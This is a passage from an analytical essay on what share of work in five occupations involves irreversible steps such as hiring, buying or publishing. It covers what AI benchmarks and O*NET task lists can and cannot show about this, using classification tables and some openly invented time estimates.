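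GDPval and the Remote Labor Index also leave out much of the work that involves repeated irreversible steps. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on communication between people, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require dealing with the client during the work. Such tasks are harder to benchmark than report writing, because only one model can be the first to negotiate with a given supplier.

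High scores on these benchmarks are therefore good evidence that AI can do the preparation for a task that ends in a single irreversible step. They are weaker evidence that it can do interviews, negotiations and experiments, where the worker has to act to learn what to do next. Neither benchmark records which tasks would normally end with somebody sending, signing or publishing the file, so they also can't be used to estimate what share of tasks need an irreversible step.

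### An example with five occupations

A rough classification of real task lists from five occupations shows how much the share of work that needs an irreversible step depends on definitions. Four of the occupations roughly match kinds of work with obvious irreversible steps: recruiters (hiring), purchasing agents (contracts), public relations specialists (publication) and biological technicians (laboratory experiments). The fifth is software developers, and people use agents most for software.

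O\*NET OnLine lists 26 tasks for recruiters, whom it calls human resources specialists, 18 for public relations specialists, and 17 each for biological technicians and software developers. These lists include both core and less central tasks. For purchasing agents, the example uses seven of the core tasks in *Purchasing Agents, Except Wholesale, Retail, and Farm Products*.

On a strict reading, a task counts as needing an irreversible step only if its description includes a step that informs or commits someone outside the organisation, creates a legal fact or uses up material. On a broad reading, it also counts if the work would usually involve such a step. Writing a press release counts only on the broad reading, because the draft can be changed until someone releases it. Conversations with colleagues don't count on either reading, since a manager can usually correct a mistake inside the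 organisation.

| Occupation | Irreversible steps named in the tasks | Strict task share | Broad task share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | Hiring; describing the job to applicants; telling them the status of their application; securing temporary staff | 4 of 26 (15%) | 13 of 26 (50%) |
| Purchasing agent | Buying; asking for bids; negotiating contracts | 3 of 7 (43%) | 4 of 7 (57%) |
| Public relations specialist | Answering the media; posting online; giving speeches; responding publicly to incidents; buying advertising | 5 of 18 (28%) | 12 of 18 (67%) |
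| Biological technician | Collecting samples; preparing specimens; running tests; ordering supplies; feeding animals | 5 of 17 (29%) | 7 of 17 (41%) |
| Software developer | None | 0 of 17 (0%) | 4 of 17 (24%) |

Another person would classify some of these tasks differently. For example, reviewing job applications counts only on the broad reading here, because the employer can look at an application again while the job is open. Someone who thinks employers almost never do so could reasonably count it on the strict reading too.

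The table also counts harmless and serious steps equally. Feeding laboratory animals counts as one task because nobody can get the feed back. It is even intrinsically irreversible, because the animals would starve if someone could take the feed back. Hiring a person also counts as one task.

The strict count of zero for software developers is probably too low. Their task list includes modifying software and coordinating its installation, but has no separate task for releasing it to users, which is when a fault can start to affect customers. A task list can therefore miss the irreversible step. Counting only the developers' 11 core tasks makes little difference, since none needs an irreversible step on the strict reading and three do on the broad one.

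Counting tasks also ignores how often people do them, because each task counts once. In Voorhees Center's *Human Resources Specialists*, a profile based on O\*NET data, recruiters report hiring people more than once a month and updating their knowledge of equal-opportunity law less often, though more than once a year. Voorhees Center's *Public Relations Specialists* lists answering the media as something done more than once a week.

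O\*NET doesn't record how long each task takes, so estimating the share of working time spent on irreversible actions requires further assumptions. The next table uses invented figures for a 40-hour week. Brief steps include sending a message, placing an order, releasing software or adding a chemical to a sample. Continuous work includes live conversations with outsiders and handling samples in ways that gradually change them.

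| Occupation | Assumed brief steps | Assumed continuous work | Time share, brief steps only | Time share, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiter | 60 of 30 seconds | 10 hours | 1.3% | 26% |
| Purchasing agent | 24 of 1 minute | 6 hours | 1.0% | 16% |
| Public relations specialist | 36 of 1 minute | 7 hours | 1.5% | 19% |
| Biological technician | 200 of 15 seconds | 11 hours | 2.1% | 30% |
| Software developer | 5 of 2 minutes | 2 hours | 0.4% | 5% |

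The gap between the last two columns matters more than the exact numbers. Even if every brief step took twice as long, brief steps would take up less than 5 per cent of the time in all five occupations. Including continuous work raises the share to between 5 and 30 per cent. In continuous work, preparation is much harder to separate from irreversible action. A recruiter can reread an email before sending it, but in an interview the applicant hears each sentence as the recruiter says it.

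Irreversible steps can be central to a job even if they take up little of the worker's time. O\*NET OnLine rates both buying goods and negotiating contracts at 88 out of 100 for importance to purchasing agents. A purchasing agent who did everything except place orders and agree to contracts would be of little use to an employer, unless somebody else took those steps.

The average of the five occupations can't stand in for the whole economy, because there are so few of them and they were chosen deliberately. An estimate for the economy would also have to weight each occupation by employment. Singulariki lists about 917,000 recruiters and 76,000 biological technicians. The simple average of these two occupations' strict task shares is 22 per cent, but the average weighted by employment is 16 per cent, because there are about 12 times as many recruiters as technicians.

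Data on how people use AI don't show who takes the irreversible steps. Singulariki also reports which of each occupation's tasks come up in conversations with Claude. For biological technicians, analysing data and writing reports came up about 20 times as often as research that includes collecting samples. For recruiters, telling applicants the status of their application was one of the two most common tasks. But if Claude drafts a rejection and the recruiter sends it, the data record AI use for that task even though the recruiter took the irreversible step.
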